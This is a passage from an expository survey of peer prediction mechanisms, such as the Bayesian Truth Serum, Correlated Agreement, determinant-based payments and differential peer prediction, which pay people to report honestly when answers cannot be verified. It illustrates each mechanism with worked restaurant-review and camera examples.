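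At the good restaurant, a match on "bad" pays 1/0.4 = 2.50 and a match on "good" pays 1/0.8 = 1.25. A diner who ate badly expects 0.4 × 2.50 = 1 for honesty and 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 for lying. One who ate well expects 1 for honesty and 0.50 for lying. An honest answer always earns 1 on average, because the payment for a match is 1 divided by the chance of a match. A false answer x earns P(x | s)/P(x | x) on average, which is below 1 whenever the self-predicting condition holds. The method works with two people and any number of answers. However, payments can be very large. If even the people who hold an answer forecast it at 1%, a match on it pays 100.

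In Radanovic and Faltings's mechanism, a person's information score doesn't use her own forecast, and her prediction score doesn't use her own answer. They call such a payment decomposable, and they also prove that no decomposable payment is strictly truthful for three or more answers without some restriction on how people update their beliefs.

To illustrate the proof, suppose diners at restaurants A and B report whether service was slow, normal or fast. At both, diners who had slow service expect a peer to report slow, normal or fast with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Diners who had fast service have their own beliefs, which are also the same at both restaurants. Only diners who had normal service have different beliefs at the two restaurants, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 at A, and 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 at B.

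Let Δ(slow) be the extra pay for answering "slow" rather than "normal" when the peer had slow service, and let Δ(fast) be the same difference when the peer had fast service. These payments can depend on the peer's forecast, but peers with slow or fast service make the same forecasts at both restaurants, so Δ(slow) and Δ(fast) are the same at both. The expected extra pay must be positive for diners with slow service and negative for those with normal service. Both groups give "normal" the same probability, so that term cancels when we subtract the second expectation from the first. At A, this leaves 0.05·Δ(slow) − 0.05·Δ(fast) > 0. At B, the signs flip, leaving −0.05·Δ(slow) + 0.05·Δ(fast) > 0, which contradicts the inequality at A.

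However, these two restaurants could not both exist if diners shared a prior. Under a shared prior, the proportion of pairs with slow and fast service must be the same whichever diner we start from. Diners with fast service must then give "slow" and "normal" equal probabilities at A, but give "slow" 1.8 times the probability of "normal" at B, so they can't make the same forecast at both. The theorem therefore limits designers who allow any pattern of beliefs, but it doesn't rule out decomposable payments that rely on a shared prior, such as the Bayesian Truth Serum in an infinite crowd.

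### Fining inconsistent reports

*Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) avoids the theorem by linking each person's answer to her forecast. People who share a prior and hold the same signal make the same forecast. The paper's divergence-based Bayesian Truth Serum pairs each person with a random peer, scores her forecast against the peer's answer, and fines her 1 if they gave the same answer but different forecasts.

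Suppose a diner at the good restaurant eats well but writes "bad". If she keeps her honest forecast of 0.2, she pays the fine whenever her peer ate badly, which costs her 0.2 on average. She can avoid the fine by also changing her forecast to 0.4, but this lowers her forecast score by 0.08. After either meal, the cheapest lie costs 0.08, the same margin as in the original payment table, where the company knew the prior.

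The method works for two or more people and any number of answers, without the self-predicting condition. Different signals must lead to different beliefs about a peer, and whatever signal a person holds, every answer from a peer must be possible. Without the second condition, a liar could pick an answer that no honest peer could give and never risk a fine. Exact matches almost never happen when signals are on a continuous scale, so the method draws an interval width at random and counts two answers as matching if they fall within the same interval.

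The obvious weakness is that honest people round their forecasts differently. A designer can fine only differences above some tolerance, but that tolerance must separate people who hold the same signal from people who don't, and choosing it takes some knowledge of the population. Radanovic and Faltings give a version for three or more people that needs no tolerance. It fines a person if her answer matches one peer's but not a second peer's, while her forecast is closer to the second peer's. This version allows modest differences in people's priors. For private beliefs that differ more freely, Radanovic and Faltings (2015), in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs*, could offer only a weakly truthful version.

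### Letting another participant do the updating

In the original peer prediction method, the company uses the prior to turn a report into a forecast. Zhang and Chen have another participant make the forecast instead. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla eat at the good restaurant and each reports on the meal. The company shows Ann's report to Ben, who then forecasts Carla's. It scores Ben's forecast against Carla's report and pays that score to both Ben and Ann. Ann therefore wants Ben to forecast well, and he can do that only if she told him the truth. In the same way, Carla sees Ben's report and forecasts Ann's, and Ann sees Carla's report and forecasts Ben's.

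If Ann and Ben both ate badly, Ben gives Carla a 1/2 chance of a bad meal when Ann is honest and a 1/3 chance when she lies. If only Ann ate badly, his forecasts are 1/3 and 1/6. Either way, the lie moves his forecast by 1/6, which lowers Ann's expected payment by 2 × (1/6)² = 0.056 under the quadratic rule of the original table. She loses the same amount if she ate well and writes "bad".

For this to work, Ann's signal must still give Ben information about Carla that his own signal doesn't. Zhang and Chen call this condition second-order stochastic relevance. For any two signals a participant might hold, one true and one false, there must be some peer, with a signal that is possible given the true one, who would forecast everyone else's answers differently if he heard the false signal instead. If the peer considers the false signal impossible, he ignores it and forecasts from his own signal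 alone.

The condition fails at a restaurant where every diner can always taste whether the fish is fresh. Ordinary stochastic relevance holds there, since Ann can infer from her own signal exactly what the others tasted. But Ben has tasted the fish himself. If Ann writes "frozen" on a fresh day, he knows she is wrong and still forecasts that Carla will write "fresh", so the lie doesn't reduce Ann's payment. Paying a dollar for matching answers would work at this restaurant.

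With more than three participants, Ben has to forecast everyone else's answers jointly. In a group of twelve diners with two possible answers, he has to give probabilities for 1,024 combinations, although the company could avoid this by splitting the diners into groups of three. Zhang and Chen also describe a version without rounds, in which Ben states in advance what he would forecast after each report Ann might make.

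### Does any mechanism work for every relevant prior?

Zhang and Chen asked whether a detail-free mechanism could be strictly truthful under every prior that satisfies stochastic relevance. The divergence-based serum answers much of the question for interchangeable participants, because it needs only two people, some chance of every answer, and signals that change a person's belief about a single peer. It doesn't work in the card game where the number of 1s is always even, because every player forecasts 1/2 for any one peer and nobody is fined. Zhang and Chen's mechanism works in that game, since a player who knows two cards can deduce the third, but neither mechanism works in the restaurant full of fishmongers.

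If we take the question literally, though, the answer is yes. The participants know the prior, and the designer may ask them for anything. The company can therefore ask each person for her signal and the entire prior, fine her if her stated prior differs from her neighbour's, and use her neighbour's stated prior to run peer prediction on her signal. When the others are honest, she is fined for stating any prior but the true one. Her neighbour has supplied the true prior, so stochastic relevance makes her true signal the only best answer, just as if the company had known the prior itself. The same formula works for both the card game and the fishmongers.

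Cvitanić and colleagues judged this scheme unworkable in practice, so it answers the question without helping anyone run a survey. The remaining question is how little a designer can ask participants for and still cover every relevant prior. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many mechanisms proposed since Prelec's and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

*Simple bets to elicit private signals* (2021) observes that methods pairing an answer with a prediction assume that participants differ only in the signals they received. All the mechanisms below also assume that people care about their average pay.

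| Mechanism | What each person reports | People needed | Conditions on the shared prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | An answer and a forecast of the shares of all answers | A large crowd, of a size that depends on the prior | People are interchangeable, and different signals lead to different forecasts |
| Robust version | One of two answers and a forecast | 3 | People are interchangeable, and both signals are always possible |
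| Multi-valued version | An answer and a forecast | 2 | Self-predicting |
| Divergence-based version | An answer and a forecast | 2 | The same signal leads to the same forecast, different signals lead to different ones, and every answer is always possible |
| Zhang and Chen's mechanism | An answer, then a forecast after seeing someone else's answer | 3 | Second-order stochastic relevance |
| Asking for the whole prior | An answer and the complete prior | 2 | Stochastic relevance |

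## Can answers to many similar questions replace the prior?

Asking for forecasts gives every participant extra work. A company whose diners review many restaurants can get similar information from the reviews, which show how common each answer is and how often two diners give each pair of answers.

Suppose Ann and Ben eat at the same ten restaurants. At each one, their two meals follow the prior of the good restaurant: both eat badly 10% of the time, both eat well 60% of the time, and they differ 30% of the time. Their meals at one restaurant are independent of their meals at the others. The prior now describes the whole group of restaurants, and the company sees ten draws from it.

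### Subtracting the matches that happen by chance

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh based a payment on this idea in 2013. In a simple version, Ann earns a dollar if her answer about a restaurant matches Ben's answer about the same restaurant, and loses a dollar if it matches his answer about a different restaurant. The second comparison adjusts for matches that would happen by chance.

| Population | Ann's meal | Expected pay for "bad" | Expected pay for "good" |
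|---|---|---|---|
| Good restaurants | Bad | 0.40 − 0.25 = **0.15** | 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15 |
| Good restaurants | Good | 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 | 0.80 − 0.75 = **0.05** |
| Mirror restaurants | Bad | 0.80 − 0.75 = **0.05** | 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 |
| Mirror restaurants | Good | 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15 | 0.40 − 0.25 = **0.15** |

One formula makes honesty strictly best in both populations. If q is the chance Ann gives to Ben having had a bad meal at this restaurant, and p is the share of bad meals overall, she expects to gain 2(q − p) by writing "bad" instead of "good", so the switching point is p. With a single question the company had to choose the switching point in advance, but here Ben's other answers set it to the right share in each population.

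The formula can also separate the two diners for whom payments for a single answer failed. One ate badly where the counts were (2, 3), the other ate well where they were (3, 2), and both thought their peer had a 1/2 chance of a bad meal. But the first expects 0.4 of meals at other restaurants to be bad, and the second expects 0.6. The first therefore expects to earn 0.10 from writing "bad", and the second expects to earn 0.10 from writing "good".

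The rule needs only two questions and works whenever one diner's bad meal makes a peer's bad meal at the same restaurant more likely. With two possible answers, this is the self-predicting condition. Ann doesn't have to know the share of bad meals, as long as she believes that her own bad meal is stronger evidence about Ben's meal at this restaurant than about his meals elsewhere. If she writes "good" every time, she matches Ben equally often on both comparisons and earns zero on average, while honest answers earn her 7.5 cents.

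### More than two answers

With three or more answers, subtracting chance matches can fail. Suppose the company asks whether a meal was poor, good or excellent, and the two diners' answers have these probabilities:

| Ann's meal | Ben: poor | Ben: good | Ben: excellent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Good | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Excellent | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

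After an excellent meal, Ann gives Ben a 0.25 chance of an excellent meal and a 0.60 chance of a good one. Writing "excellent" earns her 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 on average, and writing "good" earns her 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. She lies even though the population is self-predicting, because good and excellent meals are evidence for each other. The simple rule is safe only if each signal makes every other signal less likely.

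Victor Shnayder and co-authors addressed this in 2016 with the Correlated Agreement mechanism. The company lists the pairs of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance, which here are poor with poor and any pair in which both answers are good or excellent. Ann earns a dollar if her answer forms a listed pair with Ben's answer about the same restaurant, and loses a dollar if it forms one with his answer about a different restaurant. After an excellent meal, she now expects 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15 from writing either "good" or "excellent", and −0.15 from writing "poor".

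She no longer gains by lying, but she doesn't lose by calling an excellent meal good. The mechanism guarantees informed truthfulness, which means that everyone being honest is an equilibrium that pays at least as much as any other combination of strategies, and strictly more than any in which people answer without using their signals. Honesty is strictly best only if no two answers have the same list of partners.

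The company must know the list or estimate it from the reports. The probability that both diners have an excellent meal is 0.05 in the table and would be 0.04 if their experiences were independent, so the company must detect a difference of 0.01. After 290 restaurants, the standard error of its estimate is still about 0.01. In the paper discussed below, Kong compares mechanisms and estimates that an approximate guarantee takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² questions, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the probability of exceeding it.

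### Populations that look the same with the labels swapped

No payment that relies only on the list could separate "good" from "excellent" in this population. Imagine a second population in which Ann's good and excellent meals are swapped. The list stays the same, because both answers have the same partners. Let A be Ann's average pay when the reports follow the first population, and B when they follow the second. In the first population, she earns A if she is honest and B if she swaps the two words. In the second, she earns B if she is honest and A if she swaps them. Strict truthfulness in both populations would require both A > B and B > A, which is impossible.

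*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, by Zheng, Yu and Chen, proves this for any payment and any number of questions, as long as people use the same strategy on every question. Shnayder and co-authors had earlier used a similar argument to show that, within a broad class of mechanisms, none is strongly truthful in more populations than Correlated Agreement. A mechanism is strongly truthful if honesty earns strictly more than any other strategy except consistently relabelling the answers.

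The argument also applies with two answers. If Ben shares Ann's tastes in one population and has opposite tastes in another, the same payment can't make honesty strictly best for Ann in both. So even with unlimited questions, no detail-free payment is strictly truthful under every prior with stochastic relevance. The company has to know something about how the answers are related, such as that people who eat at the same place tend to agree.

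Zheng, Yu and Chen also consider a designer who knows only that the true prior belongs to some set. They study payments that score each of a person's answers separately, as did every strictly truthful payment for many questions they knew of. Such a payment can be strictly truthful for every prior in the set if and only if two conditions hold. First, among the priors that give Ben's answers the same overall shares, Ann's possible beliefs must fit into a power diagram with one region for each honest answer. Second, as those shares vary, the numbers that define the diagram must vary in a way that Ben's answers to the other questions can match on average. With two questions, the numbers may change only linearly with the shares. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule meets this condition because its switching point is the share itself.

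### Paying for the determinant

Kong and Schoenebeck proposed a general principle for such payments, the Mutual Information Paradigm. Mutual information measures how much one person's answers reveal about another's. A suitable measure is zero when the answers are unrelated. It also never rises when a person distorts or randomises her answers, which is called the data processing inequality. If the company pays Ann this quantity, honesty is her best strategy whatever Ben does, so the payment is dominantly truthful. For the best-known measure, Shannon's, no formula gives the right average payment from a fixed number of questions, so the exact guarantee needed infinitely many.

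Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that avoids this problem. It uses the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For two answers, the determinant is the product of the two probabilities of agreement minus the product of the two probabilities of disagreement:

0.10 × 0.60 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0375.

The determinant is zero if the answers are unrelated and negative if they tend to differ. On average, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays exactly twice the determinant, which is the 7.5 cents above. That rule would charge honest people with opposite tastes, so Kong's mechanism bases its payment on the square of the determinant instead.

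With two possible answers, the mechanism needs four questions, which the company splits into two pairs. If Ann and Ben each gave two different answers in a pair, the pair scores 1 if their answers came in the same order and −1 if they came in the opposite order. Otherwise it scores 0. Ann's payment is the product of the two scores. Each pair's average score is twice the determinant, or 0.075, and the pairs are independent, so she earns 0.075², or about 0.0056, on average. With C possible answers, the company needs at least 2C questions. It splits them into two halves, tallies Ann's and Ben's answers for each half in a C-by-C table, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables.

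Ann's strategy multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. If she writes "good" after half of her bad meals, for example, the determinant halves and her average payment falls to a quarter. The determinant keeps its full size only if she is honest or always swaps "good" and "bad". Ben's strategy also multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1, but Ann can't affect that number, so honesty is always among her best choices. Always swapping the labels pays her just as much, as the argument about swapped labels implies for any payment that covers both kinds of taste.

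The incentive can be very weak. With two answers, Ann gains a dollar, loses a dollar or gets nothing, and she gets nothing about 97% of the time. To pay her a dollar on average, the company would have to raise the stakes to about 178 dollars. In the population with poor, good and excellent meals, the determinant is 0.0003. With six questions, her average payment is about three millionths of a dollar, so the stakes would have to be over 300,000 dollars to pay her a dollar on average.

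### The smallest number of questions

*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* studies payments that average zero when the reports are unrelated and that neither person can raise by distorting her answers, whatever the population. It proves that with three or fewer questions, any such payment averages zero even when the reports are related, so no formula works. With two possible answers and four or five questions, the squared determinant is the only formula that works, apart from multiples of it. With six questions, there are others.

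With two possible answers, the average payment over k questions is a sum of products of at most k probabilities, so it is a polynomial of degree k or less. It must be zero whenever the determinant is zero, so the determinant divides it. It also cannot be negative, because Ann could always answer at random and earn zero. If the determinant divided it only once, it would change sign with the determinant, so the determinant must divide it twice. The squared determinant has degree four, so the payment needs at least four questions.

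Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can use just two questions because it assumes that diners tend to agree. The bound of four questions applies to payments that must also work for people who tend to disagree.

The same paper reduces the swings in pay by averaging over all three ways to pair up four questions, whereas Kong's formula uses only one. Ann then receives 67 cents if exactly two combinations of answers occur, twice each, and both her answer and Ben's differ between the two. She pays 33 cents if all four combinations occur once each, and otherwise no money changes hands. No other four-question formula with the same average payment has a smaller spread.

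Kong (2026) proved in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that if both people have n possible answers, 2n questions are necessary as well as sufficient. If one person has more possible answers than the other, that person's average payment must be zero in every population, however many questions the company asks. A company that collects five-star ratings from Ann and a yes or no from Ben therefore can't reward Ann under these requirements.

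Suppose Ann has three possible answers, Ben has two, and Ann never uses her third. If she replaces some of her first answers with the third at random, her pay can't change, because the company could merge the two answers without losing information. If her choice between them carried a little information instead, her pay could only rise. Her pay is therefore at a minimum when she chooses at random, and because it is a polynomial, it is flat there. Kong repeats this for her second answer to show that the company could gradually turn all of Ann's answers into one without changing her pay. A constant answer earns zero, so Ann earned zero from the start. Every population with three answers for Ann and two for Ben is a distorted version of one in which she uses only two, so she earns zero in all of them.

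The 2n bound does not cover every case, even when the scales match. With three or more possible answers, the determinant can be zero although the answers given are related, and then everybody earns nothing on average. This happens, for instance, if one row of the table is the average of two others.

Kong gives a four-question payment that avoids both problems but offers a weaker guarantee. The average payment for honest answers is positive whenever the answers are related, for any scales, and no one can gain by relabelling answers, answering at random or mixing the two. But it does not stop people from merging answers. In the population with poor, good and excellent meals, Ann earns 0.038 on average by answering honestly and 0.047 if she writes "good" after every excellent meal.

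The number of questions can also vary. In one scheme from *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, the company keeps asking until Ann repeats her first answer. She earns a dollar if Ben's answers to the first and last questions match, and loses a dollar if his answers to the first two match. This takes n + 1 questions on average and rewards her whenever her answers are informative, even if the determinant is zero. A faster version takes at most three questions on average, but its payment grows with the number of questions, so Ann could raise it by avoiding her first answer for as long as she is willing to continue.

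### When people don't treat the questions alike

All of these payments rely on the questions looking alike in advance. Suppose half of the restaurants in the guide are of the good type, where a quarter of meals are bad, and half are of the worse type from the start of the report, where 60% are bad. The company mixes the two types, but diners can tell them apart from the menu. Ben's answer about a random other restaurant is then "bad" with probability 0.425, which becomes the switching point for both types.

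A diner who eats badly at a good restaurant thinks her peer has a 0.4 chance of a bad meal, which is below the cutoff of 0.425, so she writes "good". One who eats well at a worse restaurant thinks her peer has a 0.45 chance of a bad meal, so she writes "bad". Both lie, even though the payment would be strictly truthful for either type of restaurant alone. The company can fix this by comparing Ann's answer only with Ben's answers about restaurants of the same type, but it has to notice every difference that the diners notice.

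The second assumption is that people use the same strategy on every question. It matters little for payments that score each answer separately, because Ann's answer to one question doesn't affect her pay for another. Zheng, Yu and Chen prove that such payments can elicit the same things with or without the assumption. The determinant payment depends on Ann's answers jointly, and people who see all the questions first may well choose their answers together. For example, a student who grades a batch of essays may avoid giving every essay a failing grade.

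Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, shows that Ann still can't gain from answering the questions as a set, as long as Ben treats his questions separately. With four questions, a pair can add to her average pay only if she had two different signals and reports two different answers. She can then report them in the right order or reverse them. No strategy earns more than reporting both pairs correctly, but reversing both earns the same.

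Honesty is no longer dominant if Ben answers his questions as a set. Suppose the two always have the same signal, which is equally likely to be "high" or "low". If both ignore their signals and write "high, low, high, low", each earns a dollar every time. If both are honest, each pair of questions scores 1 only when its two signals differ, so they earn 25 cents on average. The uninformed strategy pays four times as much, so informed truthfulness fails too. Giving each person the questions in a separate random order should make this harder, because neither would know which of the other's answers the company will compare with each of hers.

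### Scoring forecasts without outcomes

Some companies want forecasts instead of answers, such as the probability that a start-up will succeed, long before anyone can know the outcome. Surrogate scoring rules, developed by Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen, replace the outcome with a noisy substitute built from other people's reports and correct the score for the substitute's errors.

Suppose the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time, whatever the truth. If S(yes) and S(no) are the scores a forecast would get for each outcome, the company pays

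(0.8·S(yes) − 0.2·S(no)) / 0.6

when the stand-in is "yes", and the same with the two scores exchanged when it is "no". Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 90% for "yes" has S(yes) = 0.98 and S(no) = −0.62, so it earns about 1.51 or −1.15. If the truth is "yes", the average is 0.8 × 1.51 − 0.2 × 1.15 = 0.98, exactly what the forecaster would have earned if the company had known the truth.

The company learns the error rates from many questions, so the guarantee is only approximate when the number of questions is finite. The method also assumes that people's signals are related only through the truth. If all the forecasters had read the same misleading article, the stand-in would reflect their shared mistake.

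A designer may prefer to ask for a summary, such as an expected value, instead of a full forecast. Zheng, Yu and Chen consider two people whose signals are related only through the truth, and a designer who is uncertain how accurate those signals are. They show that no payment that scores each answer separately can elicit a linear summary unless the full forecast can be worked out from the summary.

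### Rewards that aren't proportional to the score

An employer who pays a bonus only for high scores can make lying worthwhile, as the first section showed, even if honesty maximises the average score. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, stochastic dominance, which requires an honest participant to be at least as likely as one who lies to reach any threshold the employer picks. Honesty is then best for everyone who prefers a higher score.

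Correlated Agreement doesn't have this property. Suppose Ann and Ben answer two questions about good restaurants, and the company compares each of Ann's answers with both of Ben's. She gets the lowest score, −1, if her two answers differ and Ben's are the reverse of hers. This happens 4.5% of the time if she answers honestly and never if she always writes "good". If the company stops inviting people who score −1, she may do better to stop paying attention and always write "good".

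Turning the final score into a lottery fixes this, but it discards most of the information about effort in a long list of answers. Zhang and colleagues instead divide the questions into K separate groups, run a lottery for each and average the results. The score's response to effort, relative to its random variation, is then √K times that of a single lottery. With Correlated Agreement, each group needs two questions.

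When questions have two possible answers, they also propose enforced agreement, which needs no lottery. The company fixes in advance how many times each answer should appear in a person's reports. If Ann's reports don't fit, it changes some of them at random before counting her matches with Ben. Suppose the target is 50 of each, and Ann honestly reports 25 bad meals and 75 good ones. The company changes 25 of her "good" answers to "bad", and she matches Ben on 55 of the 100 questions on average. If she always writes "good", the company changes 50 of her answers and she matches him on 50 on average.

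If she writes "good" after one bad meal, the company has to change one more "good" answer to "bad". The bad meal then has a 0.6 chance of a match instead of 0.4, but the chance for the good meal whose answer was changed falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues prove that any such exchange makes every threshold harder to reach if the population is self-predicting. The target can be any split, so the company doesn't need to know the prior.

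In simulations based on people's labels of chemical compounds, enforced agreement with a bonus for high scores produced a given level of effort at a lower cost than any other mechanism tested, including those that paid in proportion to the score. The advantage grew with the level of effort the company wanted. With more than two answers, someone who relabels her signals can sometimes be more likely than an honest participant to reach a given threshold. Enforced agreement then keeps honesty the best strategy on average only if the company knows or can estimate how the answers are related.

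## What happens when participants hold different priors or perceive things differently?

Most payment rules that use participants' forecasts assume diners are interchangeable, so any two people who had the same kind of meal hold the same beliefs about everyone else. Real groups often don't fit this assumption. A critic judges more harshly than an ordinary diner, and students who grade one another's essays differ in how carefully they read.

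The critic from the first section dislikes 40% of meals, while the diner dislikes 25%. After a bad meal, the diner puts the chance that the critic's meal was also bad at 0.55, and after a good meal she puts it at 0.35. By Bayes' rule, the critic puts the chance that the diner's meal was bad at 0.34 after a bad meal of his own and 0.19 after a good one. So when both have bad meals, they give the same answer but make different forecasts about each other.

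This breaks the payment that divides by a peer's forecast. A match on "bad" now pays the diner 1/0.34, or 2.91, and a match on "good" pays 1/0.81, or 1.23. After a good meal, she expects 0.35 × 2.91 = 1.02 from writing "bad" and 0.65 × 1.23 = 0.80 from writing "good", so she lies. The payment works only if the critic's forecast of the diner's answer equals her forecast of his. Witkowski and Parkes's method of shifting a peer's forecast depends on the same symmetry. The fine for giving the same answer with a different forecast would punish both of them even when they are honest.

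### Paying for a better forecast

If people differ but all know how they differ, one of them can do the translating. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, call their method differential peer prediction. It works as follows with Ann, Ben and Carla:

1. Ben and Carla each report whether their meal was good or bad.
2. The company tosses a coin to make one of them the target and the other the source. Suppose Ben is the target.
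3. Ann, the expert, forecasts Ben's answer using only her own meal.
4. The company shows Ann Carla's answer, and Ann forecasts Ben's answer again.

The company gives each forecast a logarithmic score against Ben's actual answer. Schoenebeck and Yu offer two sets of payments:

| Version | Ann (expert) | Ben (target) | Carla (source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source version | first score + second score | 0 | second score − 3 × first score |
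| Target version | first score + second score | second score − first score | −2 × first score |

In the source version, Carla earns more if her answer helps Ann forecast, as in Zhang and Chen's mechanism. Ben's pay doesn't depend on his answer, but he answers before the coin toss, when there is still an even chance that Ann will see his answer instead of Carla's.

The target version pays Ben when Carla's answer makes Ann more confident of what he wrote. Suppose Carla loves heavily salted food, which the other two hate, and everyone knows it. The meals she finds good are then the ones an ordinary diner would call bad. The good restaurant is otherwise unchanged. If Ann had a bad meal, she first puts the probability that Ben writes "bad" at 0.4. She raises it to 0.5 if Carla writes "good" and lowers it to 0.33 if Carla writes "bad".

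| Ben's report | Carla writes "good" | Carla writes "bad" | Average after Ben's bad meal | Average after Ben's good meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 0.22 | −0.18 | **0.020** | −0.047 |
| "Good" | −0.18 | 0.11 | −0.038 | **0.009** |

Ben does better by being honest, and the same is true if Ann ate well. The company never needs to know about the salt.

### Why the score is logarithmic

Ben's payment looks odd, because he is the one being forecast and his own report decides which outcome occurred. It works because of Bayes' rule. If a, b and c are the signals of Ann, Ben and Carla, then

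P(b | a, c) / P(b | a) = P(c | a, b) / P(c | a).

The left side is the factor by which Carla's answer raised Ann's probability for Ben's answer, and Ben's payment is the logarithm of that factor. The right side is the factor by which Ben's answer would have raised Ann's probability for Carla's. Ben is therefore paid as if Ann had used his report to forecast Carla's answer, and he does best if that forecast is accurate. Schoenebeck and Yu show that the information score in the Bayesian Truth Serum is a special case, in which one participant makes the first forecast and the crowd's actual shares serve as the second forecast.

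Other scoring rules don't have this symmetry. In Schoenebeck and Yu's counterexample with three signals, the quadratic rule pays the target 0.088 on average for reporting honestly and 0.099 for reporting the second signal whenever he holds the first. The source version stays strictly truthful under any strictly proper rule, because Carla, the source, is helping someone else to forecast.

Both versions are strictly truthful if the three people share a prior, there are finitely many signals, every combination of signals is possible, and the prior satisfies second-order stochastic relevance. Zhang and Chen's mechanism also needs second-order stochastic relevance, and Schoenebeck and Yu require it for every assignment of the three roles.

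Under the same conditions, both versions are also strongly truthful. The three payments add up to twice the improvement in Ann's score, which on average is twice the information that Ben's and Carla's answers carry about each other beyond what Ann already knew. Neither Ben nor Carla can increase that information by distorting an answer, so honesty pays the group more than any other equilibrium except consistent relabelling. With a different scoring rule in the source version, honesty is still an equilibrium but may not pay the group the most.

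The method also works for answers on a continuous scale, as long as Carla's answer would change Ann's forecast whatever signal Ann received. The group then earns more by answering honestly than by using any strategies from which the true signals can't be recovered.

Ann has to answer last, which takes some coordination. If the list of answers is fixed, the company can let her answer earlier by randomly picking one of Carla's possible answers, or none. If it picks an answer, it asks Ann what she would forecast if Carla had given it, and the forecast counts only if Carla did. If it picks none, Ann forecasts without an answer from Carla, and the forecast always counts. Ann must also know who Ben and Carla are, or at least what kind of judges they are.

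A person forecasting a peer's rating can take into account details of the question that an algorithm trained on many questions misses. For example, a reviewer may like a paper but know that its topic is unpopular. An algorithm that has learned how reviewers agree across all topics will misjudge how her peer rates this paper, while an expert who has seen it can allow for the topic's unpopularity.

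### Forecasts before and after the meal

Ann could interpret Carla's answer because everybody agreed on the prior. If each person has her own view of how good the kitchen is, the company can't tell what a forecast means. Paying for matches still works if each person thinks a peer is most likely to give the same answer she would. Faltings and colleagues point out that this holds even if people have different priors and update them differently, but the good restaurant doesn't meet the condition.

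Witkowski and Parkes illustrate the problem with a digital camera. A buyer thinks the model is good with probability 0.7. A good model pleases 80% of buyers and a bad one 10%. Before her camera arrives, she forecasts a 0.59 chance that another buyer will be pleased. If her camera disappoints her, she lowers the forecast to 0.34. A more pessimistic buyer, who thinks the model is good with probability 0.06, starts with a forecast of 0.14 and raises it to 0.34 if her camera pleases her. So a forecast of 0.34 could come from either a disappointed buyer or a pleased one.

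In their solution, the company asks a buyer for one forecast before the camera arrives and another after she has used it. If the forecast rises, the company records that she was pleased, and if it falls, that she was disappointed. It infers another buyer's answer in the same way and scores both of the first buyer's forecasts against that answer. Her own inferred answer doesn't affect her pay, so she has no reason to distort it, and honest forecasts are strictly best.

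The company has to ask for the first forecast before the buyer uses the camera. If it asked for everything afterwards, the disappointed buyer could claim to have been the pessimist all along and to be pleased now. Her current forecast would be 0.34 either way, so she would earn exactly as much as by telling the truth. Before she has the camera, she doesn't know what she will later want to claim, so she does best by giving her real forecast. She doesn't need to know anyone else's prior, only that the others' beliefs also respond to what they experience.

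A travel site could ask for the first forecast at booking and the second after the stay. A conference could ask reviewers for the first after they read the title and abstract, and the second after they read the full paper. The method doesn't work for a debate people have already watched or a meal they have already eaten.

It is also limited to two signals, where a good experience always raises the forecast for "good" and a bad one lowers it. With more signals, several forecasts can rise together. In the previous section's example with poor, good and excellent meals, an excellent meal raised a diner's forecast of a peer's "good" from 0.50 to 0.60 and of "excellent" from 0.20 to 0.25, so the company couldn't tell from the rises alone which meal she had. Each person would also have to state a full probability distribution twice.

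Witkowski and Parkes simplify the second step by asking only for the answer. If y is the diner's earlier forecast of "bad", the company computes

(1 − 2δ)·y + 2δ if she writes "bad", and (1 − 2δ)·y if she writes "good",

and scores the result against a peer's answer with the quadratic rule. With δ = 0.1 at the good restaurant, her forecast of 0.25 becomes 0.4 after "bad" and 0.2 after "good". These are exactly the two forecasts for which the original peer prediction method needed the prior.

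The company must choose a δ that is no larger than the gap between a person's two possible posteriors and not equal to 1/2. The gap is 0.2 at the good restaurant, but only 0.024 if the counts are (10, 30). A diner there would do better to forecast 0.0625 and write "bad" whatever she ate. The formula would turn that into 0.25, which is close to what she believes after either meal, while honesty would produce 0.4 or 0.2. So the company has to know the smallest effect an experience has on anyone's beliefs. The version with two forecasts doesn't need this. Schoenebeck and Yu note that Prelec later combined before-and-after forecasts with payments to the target, reducing the number of people needed from three to two.

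### Tastes that nobody else knows about

Witkowski and Parkes let people disagree about the camera, but each person must still believe that others perceive it as she does. If Carla alone knows about her love of salt, she might forecast before the meal that 25% of the others will have a bad one, then raise this to 40% after a good meal. The company would conclude that she had a bad meal.

Changing the payment would not solve this. Carla after a good meal and an ordinary diner after a bad one had the same forecasts before the meal and have the same forecasts after it, and everybody else would read their reports in the same way. Any formula therefore gives them the same expected pay for each report, so it can't give both a strict reason to be honest. Radanovic and Faltings use a similar pair of people to prove that no mechanism can make honesty strictly best when people differ in how they perceive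 things and also hold private beliefs about those differences.

The fines in Radanovic and Faltings's earlier method for real-valued answers make sense only if people share a prior, because two honest people who read the same number off a thermometer can expect quite different readings from others if they started with different beliefs. According to Schoenebeck and Yu, that method also requires exceedingly complex reports. For private beliefs, Radanovic and Faltings instead compare a person's own reports about different objects, so she does well by using each answer for the same experience every time. Someone who always swaps "good" and "bad" is just as consistent as someone honest, so the incentive to be honest is only weak.

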